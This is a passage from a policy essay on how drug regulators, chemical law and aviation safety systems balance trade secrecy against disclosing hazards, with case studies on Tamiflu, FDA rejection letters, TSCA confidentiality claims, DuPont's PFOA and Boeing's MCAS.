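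A case report form records what happened to a patient and contains almost nothing about how to make a tablet, so patmients' privacy was a more serious reason for caution than trade secrecy. GSK protected patients by removing details that could identify them and by keeping the forms on its own system, but the second measure also let the company decide who could check its work.

### Tamiflu

Governments were stockpiling Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the flu drug oseltamivir, for a pandemic. In December 2009 reviewers from Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, wrote that without the raw data they could not say whether Tamiflu reduced serious complications and hospital admissions. On the same day Roche promised them the full clinical study reports "within the coming days", according to a BMJ article that The Tyee (2014) reproduced. A long struggle over the data followed.

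Cochrane's new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), came out more than four years after that promise. The reviewers set out to base it on the clinical study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. A companion paper in the BMJ, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), gives the results for Tamiflu. The reviewers obtained reports on 83 trials from Roche and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and formally analysed 20 of them.

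Adults who took Tamiflu for flu began to feel better 16.8 hours sooner on average (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 25.1). The reviewers found no difference in hospital admissions among adults. The drug caused nausea in about one person in 28 and vomiting in one in 22. People who took it to prevent flu were 55 per cent less likely to develop symptoms, but it caused psychiatric problems in roughly one in 94.

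The study reports were especially useful on pneumonia because they showed how weak the diagnosis was, which readers could not have learned from the number of cases alone. Tamiflu appeared to prevent one case for every 100 adults treated, but that figure included unverified pneumonia. In the five trials with a more detailed diagnostic form, the effect was not statistically significant, and no report described a laboratory test or other diagnostic confirmation.

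Disclosing the full reports did not end the argument over Tamiflu (oseltamivir). *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* summarises the dispute two years later. Both sides accepted that the drug shortens symptoms by up to a day. Observational studies, which compare patients who took the drug with others who did not, consistently suggested that it reduces deaths among the severely ill, but no randomised trials were available to settle that question. The summary still recommended Tamiflu for hospital patients with confirmed flu. Disclosure therefore corrected what doctors could conclude from the existing trials but could not provide evidence those trials had not collected.

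### The European route

The EMA, which assesses new medicines for the European Union, now discloses much more of what companies submit than the FDA does. Under its Policy 0070, which took effect in 2015, the EMA publishes the clinical reports behind the applications it has assessed, without waiting for requests. A company may propose redactions, but it must justify each one, and the agency makes the final decision. The EMA also usually publishes an explanation when it refuses an application, and often when a company withdraws one. The FDA has no counterpart to these documents, according to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026).

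In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA*, a drug company challenged the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report on its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Someone had requested the report under the EU's general law on access to documents. PTC argued that the agency should presume such reports to be confidential as a whole. In 2020 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that an agency does not have to apply such a presumption. A company that objects must show specifically how releasing particular passages would harm its commercial interests, and the risk must be foreseeable, not hypothetical.

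This is close to the opposite of the American position under Exemption 4, where a company may need to show little more than that it customarily keeps the information private. The difference matters most for hazards, because a company can easily show that it has never published a table of deaths but would struggle to explain which competitor could exploit it and how.

European disclosure also has gaps. The EMA suspended publication of reports for most drugs in late 2018, around the time it moved from London to Amsterdam, and did not resume until 2023. Even under a strong legal rule, an agency needs staff to process the reports. Policy 0070 also does not extend to individual patient records, which Le Noury and colleagues needed to count the harms in Study 329 again.

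### The FDA starts publishing its letters

The 2010 task force proposed that the FDA release complete response letters as soon as it sent them, but the agency never acted on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, supported publication at his confirmation hearing and then decided against it. Someone would have had to redact every letter, and Josh Morrison, president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes Gottlieb's explanation in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*: "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources."

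In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. It cited a finding that companies had not mentioned 85 per cent of its safety and efficacy concerns, and complained that firms kept repeating one another's mistakes. The agency called the release "radical transparency", but every letter concerned a drug it had since approved, and its older practice already allowed it to publish such letters.

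In September 2025, without first changing its regulations, the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly after sending them. Staff would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but leave in the companies' names.

Even CSPI, a consumer group that campaigns for more disclosure, found the legal basis for releasing the letters without a change in regulations "unclear" (CSPI, 2026). It pointed out that the FDA had previously said it would need to change its regulations, because releasing a letter reveals that an application exists.

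### The companies' objections

On 20 April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling filed a citizen petition, a formal request for agency action, on behalf of a drug company it did not name. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) describes the petition's arguments. The firm had examined 127 letters about unapproved applications and found that at least 36 concerned applications nobody had publicly acknowledged. If that count is right, the FDA broke its own regulations, and no benefit to the public can excuse that. The remedy is to amend the regulations, which requires the agency to publish a proposal and consider comments.

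The petition also argued that the FDA had changed its policy without explaining why or considering that companies had relied on the old one. It warned that publishing a trade secret would be a taking, though it did not accuse the agency of having done so yet. After *Monsanto*, the takings claim would be most persuasive for applications submitted while the regulations still promised secrecy.

The main commercial complaint was that competitors could benefit for free from lessons that the applicant had spent months and a great deal of money learning. The FDA had promoted the letters as a way to help companies avoid "blind alleys", and the petition treated this as an admission that the letters give competitors shortcuts. The complaint has some force, especially where a letter discusses trial design in detail. The petition identified four letters that it said revealed highly sensitive clinical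 information of this kind.

But the petition also objected that in almost half of the letters the FDA "did not redact substantive deficiency information". Publication is meant to disclose those deficiencies, because without them readers would learn that the agency had rejected a drug but not why. Disclosure that helps competitors also helps patients, because a second company that learns about a dangerous dose or a useless trial design can avoid testing it on people.

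Companies also worry that a letter gives only the regulator's side and that bad publicity could scare off investors before a company has fixed the problems. Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters* reports that Capricor Therapeutics, whose letter about a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy was in the September batch, complained that the FDA had not warned it and had misread its efficacy data. But Capricor was able to publish its reply at once. Other companies have accepted the practice. Disc Medicine released its own letter when it announced a rejection in February 2026, and BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that its chief executive told investors "we're actually proud to be part of that".

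The petition's formal request was more modest than its arguments. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters* explains that the company wanted notice before the FDA published a letter and ten days to object. The FDA already notifies companies when someone requests possibly confidential records under the Freedom of Information Act. Dickos and Butler note that advance notice would also let a company sue to stop a release. A company would struggle to keep its application secret while suing in open court, but a company that had already announced its application could significantly delay the release.

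Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, has proposed a version closer to European practice. She told Craven that companies could identify each passage they want removed by page and line and explain why it is a trade secret or confidential commercial information. The FDA would then decide whether to remove it. This seems a fair compromise, since the company knows best which details a rival could use but would not get a veto. However, the proposal would add a round of correspondence to the redaction work that discouraged Gottlieb.

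### Pauses and a planned rule

The FDA stopped releasing new letters in April 2026, after the petition arrived, but did not confirm the pause until July. A few days later, on 10 July, it posted 14 more, the earliest dating from 23 April, according to Fierce Biotech. Before leaving in May, Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters' contents.

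The FDA also planned to propose a rule ending the presumption that the mere existence of an application is confidential. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* that the government's July 2026 list of forthcoming regulations scheduled the proposal for October. The agency would still redact trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. Such a rule would answer the petition's best legal argument, at least for future letters. Eglovitch cautions that agencies often miss the dates on this list, sometimes by years.

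In early October the FDA still seemed committed to publishing its complete response letters. It argued in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that selective announcements by companies risk "misleading patients and investors alike". According to Studna (2026), in *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*, the agency described publishing the letters as a standing practice and said it also intended to publish clinical study reports for approved drugs. That would bring it much closer to the EMA. But on 12 November Liu (2026) reported, in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, that the releases seemed to have stopped again.

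In August 2026 the FDA signed an agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. Studna explains that the FDA may now share nonpublic information about companies and their products, which the commission can use to review filings and bring enforcement cases. A listed company that announces a rejection but leaves out the deaths is therefore more likely to be caught, even if the FDA's rejection letter stays confidential. Doctors would learn of the deaths only if the commission acted, and private companies would face less risk.

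## Confidentiality claims attached to chemical hazard data

When the FDA kept a rejection letter confidential, outsiders couldn't see what the agency had found wrong with the drug. Companies have often withheld only the name of an industrial chemical, but that can make a hazard study almost useless. If an unnamed substance damages rats' livers, a doctor can't tell whether a patient has handled it, people living beside a factory can't find out whether the factory makes it, and another laboratory can't repeat the test.

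A chemical's name can be a real trade secret. A company may have spent years finding a new molecule, and a rival that learns its structure from the name can try to make it. Publishing a chemical hazard without helping competitors is therefore harder than warning people about a heater that catches fire.

The main US law is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), which covers most industrial chemicals. Pesticides, such as those in the Monsanto case, have their own law. Under TSCA, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical, and it must report evidence that a chemical poses a substantial risk. The EPA keeps an inventory of the chemicals in commerce, with a public part and a confidential part. If a company claims a chemical's identity as confidential, the public part lists the chemical under a random six-digit number, and only the confidential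 part identifies it.

### Claims before 2016

For decades a company could often claim confidentiality by ticking a box, and the EPA had to protect the information unless it challenged the claim. To challenge a claim, officials had to ask the company for its reasons, review them, persuade the agency's lawyers to issue a denial, and then wait 30 days in case the company sued. Officials could face criminal penalties for wrongly releasing confidential information, but companies faced none for making false claims.

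*Worse than we thought* (Denison, 2010) describes a 1992 report that the EPA commissioned from a consultancy, Hampshire Research Associates. The consultants found confidentiality claims in more than a fifth of the health and safety studies that companies submitted and in more than a quarter of the notices of substantial risk. Four-fifths of the claims in the risk notices covered the chemical's identity. Denison worked for the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for more disclosure, but the consultants used the EPA's own internal records.

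One company withheld its name and the chemical's name from a notice of substantial risk. When the EPA asked why, the company replied that the health effect was "highly unusual" and that it wanted to avoid "premature and possibly unnecessary concern" while it did more research. Its stated reasons were about reputation, not about competitors copying the product.

In 2005 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95 per cent of notices for new chemicals contained some information that the company claimed as confidential. A claim for a single sales figure was enough for a notice to be counted, so the figure doesn't show how often companies hid a chemical's name. The EPA challenged only about 14 claims a year, all concerning health and safety studies of chemicals already in use, and companies withdrew nearly all of those claims.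 Officials had picked claims that looked both doubtful and important, so we can't infer from the withdrawals how many of the others were unjustified. In 2013, GAO's *Chemical Regulation* still described the share of justified claims as unknown.

There is better evidence that companies claim confidentiality less often when claiming takes more effort. Until 1982, a company notifying the EPA of a new chemical had to give reasons and evidence for a confidentiality claim. From 1979 to 1982, the first four years of these notices, companies claimed the chemical's identity as confidential in about 70 per cent of them. By 1990, after the EPA had dropped the requirement, they did so in 92 per cent. The consultants thought that companies had also learnt that nobody would challenge their claims, so the rule change probably explains only part of the rise.

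Denison also compares TSCA with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of pollution from factories. In 1988 companies made 23 trade secret claims on more than 70,000 forms for the register. They had to substantiate each claim immediately, a senior official had to certify it, and false claims carried penalties. The comparison is not quite fair, because the law behind the register allowed claims for only a few kinds of information. A factory reporting a well-known pollutant also has less to hide from competitors than the inventor of a new molecule.

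Confidentiality claims kept information from state regulators as well as competitors, because the EPA generally couldn't share the claimed data with state officials. When Illinois got access for a study, with the companies' cooperation, its regulators used the toxicity data to decide which chemicals emergency planners needed to know about. They also found companies that had apparently reported information to the EPA but failed to give it to the state as required. Industry representatives told GAO they would accept state access if the states protected the data properly, and had no objection in principle to renewing claims after a set time.

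### The dispute over names

In 2010 the EPA tried to fix the problem without a new law. The EPA's *Policy Changes To Ensure CBI Is Claimed Only for Appropriate Information* explains that the agency planned to deny most confidentiality claims for the names of chemicals in health and safety studies. The agency also set out to review more than 22,000 older cases that might contain such studies, according to its *Basic Information on Effort to Review Claims of Confidential Business Information (CBI)*. Some companies gave up claims before the agency challenged them. PCI Magazine's *EPA Releases Formerly Confidential Chemical Information* later reported that 577 chemical identities were no longer confidential and that the public had gained access to more than 1,000 studies.

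Lawyers disagreed about whether the EPA could do this. TSCA had never protected health and safety studies in general, but it protected information in them that revealed a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. Earthjustice (2012), an environmental law group, argued that a chemical's name therefore stayed secret only if it revealed one of those things. An article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argued from the Act as a whole and nearly 30 years of EPA practice that Congress had meant to protect confidential names too, while giving the public enough information to evaluate the studies. Earthjustice's reading of the exception itself is more natural, but industry can fairly say that companies had relied on the EPA's old practice when they submitted their data.

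### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules in June 2016. The new version, in the U.S. Code, requires a company to make its claim when it submits the information. The company must state that it:

- has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential
- has determined that no other federal law requires disclosure
- has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position
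- has a reasonable basis to believe that others could not readily discover the information by reverse engineering

The third statement matters because TSCA still requires the company to assert competitive harm on reasonable grounds, although Exemption 4 itself has not required proof of such harm since 2019. A company that wants to withhold a chemical's identity must also supply a generic name that describes the structure as specifically as practicable.

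Companies must substantiate their confidentiality claims with reasons and evidence, which an authorised official must certify are true. They don't have to substantiate claims for manufacturing processes, sales information, suppliers and customers, the full composition of mixtures, specific uses or production volumes. The identity of a chemical that nobody has yet offered for sale is also exempt if the company claimed it as confidential in its notice to the EPA. These exemptions are a reasonable guess at where real secrets usually lie, but they also remove a great deal of information from routine review.

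The EPA then has 90 days to decide on a confidentiality claim. It must review every claim for the identity of a chemical already on the market and at least a quarter of the other claims that need substantiation. If it denies a claim, it normally gives the company 30 days' notice before releasing the information. If the company goes to court in that time, the EPA generally can't release the information until the judge rules.

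Successful claims last ten years, except those in the exempt categories, which have no fixed end. The EPA must warn a company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and the company must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires to get another ten years. It can renew any number of times if it shows the need each time. Confidentiality also presumptively ends if the EPA bans a chemical or phases it out, though a company can ask the agency to keep some details secret.

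TSCA's confidentiality protection still doesn't cover health and safety studies, with the old exception for processes and mixtures. The current text lists molecular structures among the details that may reveal a process, so companies can still withhold some chemical names. The EPA can't use Exemption 4 to refuse a request for unprotected information. But someone has to make the request, because TSCA allows but doesn't require the EPA to publish most non-confidential information, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024).

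In the same case, the Environmental Defense Fund argued that a "study" meant the whole document, but the judges held that it meant the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it. A company can therefore ask the EPA to withhold its own name, and the laboratory's name if the company owns the laboratory or is closely affiliated with it. Readers who don't know that a manufacturer tested its own product can't allow for the conflict of interest, although the court was right that these names are irrelevant to the chemical's effects.

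The judges also allowed a gap in the EPA's review of claims that a chemical's identity is confidential. Under the agency's earlier regulations, a company that had made such a claim before putting the chemical on sale had to justify it again afterwards. Now the claim can continue without routine review until a company next reports on the chemical or something else, such as a Freedom of Information Act request, triggers a review.

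The chemical industry also won on one point. Some importers and customers know a chemical only by its inventory number, and the EPA's rule would have made the name public if they filed a report without claiming that the name was confidential. The court struck down that part of the rule because people who don't know a chemical's name can't justify keeping it secret.

### Reviews, denials and the first expiries

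The new system has produced far more decisions than the old one. EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* lists 10,693 final decisions on cases received between 22 June 2016 and 1 April 2025.

| Decision | Cases | Share of decisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| All reviewed claims approved | 6,483 | 61% |
| All reviewed claims denied | 3,042 | 28% |
| Some approved, some denied | 1,168 | 11% |

Companies lost at least part of their claim in about two-fifths of the cases that reached a decision. The EPA can deny a claim simply because the company failed to justify it properly, so a denial doesn't prove that the company was trying to hide a hazard. The figures also leave out claims exempt from review. Still, the EPA now makes more than a thousand decisions a year, compared with 14 challenges a year under the old system, and it has denied thousands of claims that the old system would almost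 certainly have left unchallenged.

The size of the backlog is unclear. The EPA counts 25,027 cases subject to review and lists 17,364 as under way, 10,693 as decided and 6,814 as needing no decision, but these three categories add up to more than the total. Even on the most favourable reading, about 7,500 cases are unresolved, and some have presumably passed the 90-day deadline. The information stays protected until the EPA acts, so a late decision doesn't hurt the company.

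The first claims under the new law reached their ten-year limit on 22 June 2026. In April, EPA (2026) published a list of claims due to expire by the end of July and promised monthly updates. The law firm Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* says the agency expects the process to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirmed that claims had begun to expire.

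If a company does nothing, its claim lapses without further notice. This should end many claims that nobody cares about any more without the EPA having to contest each one. But renewal may be easy. According to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026), the agency must review every request, but for information other than a chemical's identity, the company may resubmit the reasons it gave ten years earlier. Even if those reasons were good then, they can hardly show that the information is still worth protecting. The information also stays secret if the EPA sends its warning late or misses the deadline for a decision.

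Companies are also resisting disclosure that a court would supervise. In a case the Environmental Defense Fund brought in 2020, a federal judge ordered the EPA to produce about 84 complete notices for new chemicals under a protective order. The EPA missed the deadline of 23 March 2026 and asked for a delay because the chemical company Arkema had sued to keep its notices from being produced. Arkema argued that the order was too broad and the protection too weak. Both cases were still pending when Steptoe wrote about them in April.

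### Access for doctors, emergency workers and states

TSCA now also lets certain people see confidential information without making it public.

State, local and tribal governments can get information claimed as confidential to administer or enforce a law if they request it in writing, have an agreement with the EPA and can protect the information as well as the EPA does. This addresses the problem that Illinois exposed. Outside an emergency, a treating doctor or nurse can get the information by explaining in writing why they need it and signing a confidentiality agreement.

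In an emergency, doctors, nurses, poison control staff, public health officials and first responders can get the confidential information by asking for it, as long as they have a reasonable basis for believing it will help. The company can demand a written explanation and a confidentiality agreement, but the requester can provide both after receiving the information. Anyone who knowingly leaks the information can go to prison for up to a year, though a clinician may tell a patient what the patient needs to know for treatment.

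The Hazard Communication Standard, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1983, requires employers to tell workers about hazardous chemicals in the workplace. Manufacturers describe the hazards on labels and safety data sheets, but may withhold a chemical's exact identity as a trade secret. In 1985, a federal appeals court upheld most of the standard but sent its definition of a trade secret and its limits on workers' access to withheld identities back to OSHA. OSHA (1985) revised both.

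If a clinician treating a patient decides that there is an emergency and that treatment requires knowing a chemical's identity, the manufacturer or employer must reveal it immediately. This applies whether or not the clinician has signed anything, according to the current text as reproduced by the training company OSHAcademy. LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets* explains that the manufacturer or employer may require a confidentiality agreement as soon as circumstances permit.

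OSHA updated its Hazard Communication Standard in 2024. A manufacturer can still withhold an ingredient's exact concentration, but it must now give the narrowest applicable range from a prescribed set, according to Haynes Boone's *OSHA Plans to Amend the Hazard Communication Standard*. Workers can then learn roughly how much of a dangerous ingredient is in a drum without the manufacturer revealing the exact recipe to competitors.

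Emergency access poses little commercial risk to a company, because a doctor who learns a chemical's name is unlikely to start a rival business. It is also a limited remedy, because it comes only after someone has been exposed and depends on the doctor suspecting the right product. Outside an emergency, the TSCA agreement generally restricts the doctor to using the information for the health need stated in the request. A doctor who noticed the same illness in ten workers could use the name to treat them but might not be free to publish it as a warning to others.

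### DuPont, Elk River and fracking

Trade secrecy played a very different part in three well-known disputes over chemicals.

DuPont used PFOA, a chemical that persists in the environment and in human blood, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. The EPA alleged that the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and that it had later found the chemical in drinking water near the plant. DuPont did not report these findings as evidence of substantial risk. The EPA learnt of them about two decades later, largely from a local residents' lawyer who had obtained company documents in litigation. In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability.

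Trade secrecy was hardly an obstacle here. DuPont had not given the EPA the findings, so the agency had no confidentiality claim to review. The 2016 reform would have made no difference unless the company had filed the findings. Fear of liability and bad publicity is a much more likely explanation for the company's silence. The useful remedies were penalties for failing to report and the residents' power to demand documents in court.

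On 9 January 2014, a tank belonging to Freedom Industries leaked roughly 10,000 gallons of coal-washing chemicals into the Elk River at Charleston, West Virginia, just upstream of the city's water intake. Officials told about 300,000 people not to use their tap water. The officials soon knew that the main chemical was crude MCHM, but they had very little toxicity data to work out a safe level. Its manufacturer, Eastman, had done some animal studies but had not published them.

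Twelve days after the leak, Freedom disclosed that the tank had held a second product, whose exact identity it initially called proprietary. The secrecy claim was an obstacle, but the late reporting did more harm, because responders can't ask for the name of a chemical they don't know was in the tank. The biggest obstacle was probably the lack of research, which no disclosure rule can fix. GAO found that by 2005 the EPA had required testing for only 185 of the roughly 82,000 chemicals in its inventory.

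Trade secrecy was a much larger obstacle in fracking, in which companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. Many companies list the ingredients they use in each well on FracFocus, a public website. In an analysis of more than 39,000 of these disclosures, published in 2015, the EPA found that companies had withheld about 11 per cent of the ingredient entries as confidential, but that more than 70 per cent of the disclosures had at least one such gap. The second figure matters more to someone testing a nearby water well, because the missing ingredient might be the one to look for.

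Some wells were missing from FracFocus because not every state required companies to use it. For the wells that were listed, companies had filed reports and expressly claimed confidentiality, so better review of those claims could have helped. A format that FracFocus later introduced could also have helped. It let companies list all the chemicals in a well together, without showing which commercial product contained each one. Residents can then see what went into the ground, while competitors still have to work out the recipe for each product.

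### Parts that other laws could copy

Requiring companies to substantiate confidentiality claims when they file them is probably the easiest part of TSCA to copy. The company does the initial work, and evidence from before 2016 suggests that even this modest effort deters some weak claims. The requirement would work better with fewer exemptions than TSCA has and with published counts of what each company claims.

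TSCA rightly lets a confidentiality claim expire when a company forgets to renew it, but secrecy can continue indefinitely if the agency falls behind on reviewing renewals. A legislature could make claims lapse on a fixed date unless the agency had approved an extension, although companies would reasonably want protection in case the agency never reviewed their request. The term should also depend on how long a secret stays valuable. Ten years may be suitable for a molecule but would be far too long for most details of an AI model.

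A law that bars companies from keeping a type of information secret needs to define that information precisely. Congress excluded health and safety studies from confidentiality protection, but lawyers spent years arguing about whether the chemical's name was part of the study. A better rule would list the facts that a company must always disclose, including enough about the product for readers to tell whether the hazard affects them. If the exact name would reveal a manufacturing process, the company could instead give a trade name or a list of products that contain the chemical.

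Emergency access to confidential chemical information works best when the law specifies who is entitled to it and lets them complete the paperwork later. They also need a staffed telephone line and a label or public notice showing that information has been withheld.

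## Aviation's exchange of confidentiality for incident reports

Chemical companies report hazards because the law requires it, and most disputes are about what the regulator may then publish. But much of aviation's safety information comes from people who could easily have kept quiet. A pilot who misreads an instruction and narrowly misses a mountain may be the only person who knows why it happened, and reporting it may mean admitting to breaking a rule. The United States government therefore keeps pilots' names confidential and usually spares them a penalty if they report near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not).

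The exchange grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. Approaching Dulles airport in Virginia, the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

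### A report's path through NASA

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began operating in April 1976. Anyone may file a report, though most come from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics.

Suppose a pilot taxiing at Los Angeles in heavy rain almost turns onto closed pavement because the painted X marking it is hard to see. The pilot describes the event on a form, online or on paper, and fills in a name and address in a section at the top called the identification strip. Two analysts then screen the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

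The analysts first look for crimes and accidents, which the system excludes. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The FAA's older *Advisory Circular 00-46D* warned that these reports go out with the identifying details still in them. A pilot who has crashed therefore can't use ASRS to stay anonymous.

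If the report concerns only a near miss, an analyst may phone the pilot to clear up a detail, which would be impossible if the form were anonymous. NASA then returns the identification strip to the pilot as proof of filing, removes any other identifying details and destroys the original, so it no longer has a name that anyone could demand.

When a report describes a hazard that needs fixing, ASRS sends an alert to the organisation responsible. In 2023 it sent one about taxiway markings at Los Angeles. The airport replied that the area met the standards but the markings might be hard to identify in bad weather. It promised to enlarge the painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

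The public can read about such events in a monthly newsletter and a searchable database, although less than 20 per cent of reports enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* cautions that NASA does not verify reports, so an entry is better evidence of what a pilot thought had happened than of what actually happened.

### What the pilot gets in return

FAA regulations bar the agency from using an ASRS report in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. But the FAA may learn of the same event from someone else, such as a controller. It can then still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

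- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it

This safe harbour is fairly narrow. It doesn't protect reckless pilots or recent offenders, and the finding of a violation stands, but it gives a pilot who made an honest mistake a good reason to file a report quickly.

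Pilots would have less reason to trust a promise of confidentiality if the FAA collected the reports itself, because the FAA can ground them. When the FAA set up a reporting programme in May 1975, its administrator brought in NASA because it was separate from the bodies that enforce the rules and investigate crashes. NASA holds the reporters' names, and the FAA grants the waiver and helps pay for the system.

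A drawback of NASA's lack of power is that it can't make anyone act on an alert. An archived edition of NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* shows that in each year from 1999 to 2006, recipients answered only 24 to 36 per cent of alerts and notices. The rate among recipients other than manufacturers was higher every year, so manufacturers must have replied less often than other recipients. These figures are old, and a recipient could fix a problem without replying, but without a reply NASA can't tell whether the problem was fixed.

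Pilots have accepted this exchange. ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, up from 90,100 in 2014, and has received more than 2.3 million since it began. It now generally receives over 10,000 a month. In February 2026, a quieter month, airline and air taxi pilots filed 53 per cent of the reports and mechanics filed 3 per cent. The reports therefore contain far more information about what happens in cockpits than about maintenance, and the system was never meant to monitor how manufacturers design aircraft.

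### Company schemes and the pooled database

Airlines also collect safety information themselves. Under an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), employees report problems to their own company, and a committee that normally includes the FAA decides what to do about them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs such a programme for smaller operators. It received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

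Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) uses data that aircraft record on routine flights. An airline can search thousands of flights for landing approaches that were too fast or too steep, including ones the pilots never noticed or chose not to mention. The recordings show what the aircraft did but rarely why, so airlines also need the written reports.

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) pools data from many airlines with the FAA's own. An airline that sees a strange warning twice may dismiss it, but analysts who see the same warning at ten airlines can investigate the pattern. Pooling is meant to close the gap that the TWA 514 crash exposed.

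Two federal statutes keep this information from the public. One of them, section 44735 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, bars the FAA from disclosing it. PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §44735* lists what the section covers: ASAP reports, FOQA data, audits in which observers watch crews at work, companies' safety management systems, and analyses based on any of these, including those from ASIAS. The ban also applies to other federal agencies that get the information from the FAA. It does not cover de-identified information or affect the NTSB's powers to investigate accidents.

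An older and more general provision, section 40123, covers any safety or security information that someone gives the FAA voluntarily. The agency must make a finding before it can rely on this section. In the version that ProPublica reproduces, it must find, among other things, that disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information. The current text, in Counsel Stack's *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, extends the ban on disclosure to third parties who receive the information from the FAA.

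Neither statute requires the information to be a trade secret, or even to be commercial. A pilot's account of falling asleep has no value to a competitor, but the FAA can withhold it because other tired pilots might otherwise stop reporting.

### Accident investigations under Annex 13

After an accident, aviation relies much less on confidentiality. Operators in the United States must file a report with the NTSB within ten days, according to the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*. International investigations follow Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation.

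Investigations under Annex 13 are meant to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the companies involved. If a Boeing aircraft crashes abroad, the NTSB normally represents the United States and Boeing engineers assist it, because the investigators need their knowledge of the design to interpret the wreckage and recordings. The investigating authority, not Boeing, writes the conclusions after giving the participating countries a chance to comment. It should publish a final report, within a year if possible.

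Annex 13 restricts the release of cockpit voice recordings and witness statements, partly so that people will keep talking to investigators. But the causes that investigators find become public, even if they embarrass the manufacturer.

Indonesia's investigation of the first Boeing 737 MAX crash shows how much information an accident investigation can make public. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018. The Indonesian authority's final report, issued on 25 October 2019, reproduced a technical message in which Boeing had described the flight control software involved. But a second 737 MAX had crashed in Ethiopia before the report was issued.

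### What Boeing knew about MCAS

Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the 737 MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how the aircraft handled. In certain conditions MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings in both crashes. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

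Boeing falsely assured the FAA about when MCAS would activate, and it also withheld other information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces that information through the company's internal records.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew | Who did not know |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic" | The FAA, airlines and pilots, as far as the committee could find |
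| March 2016 | Boeing had given MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail surface at low speed | The FAA officials who agreed, hours later, to take MCAS out of the pilots' manual |
| June 2016 | An engineer had raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | The FAA |
| August 2017 | A cockpit alert meant to show that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | The FAA, airlines and pilots, until after the Lion Air crash |

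Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds to the kind of failure tested in 2012. Boeing repeated the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. At least four authorised representatives, Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check the company's compliance on its behalf, knew about the result. None of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that no rule required it to share the documents, and the committee accepted this but concluded that there should be one.

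Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the 2016 redesign, told the committee that he had not known then that MCAS depended on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

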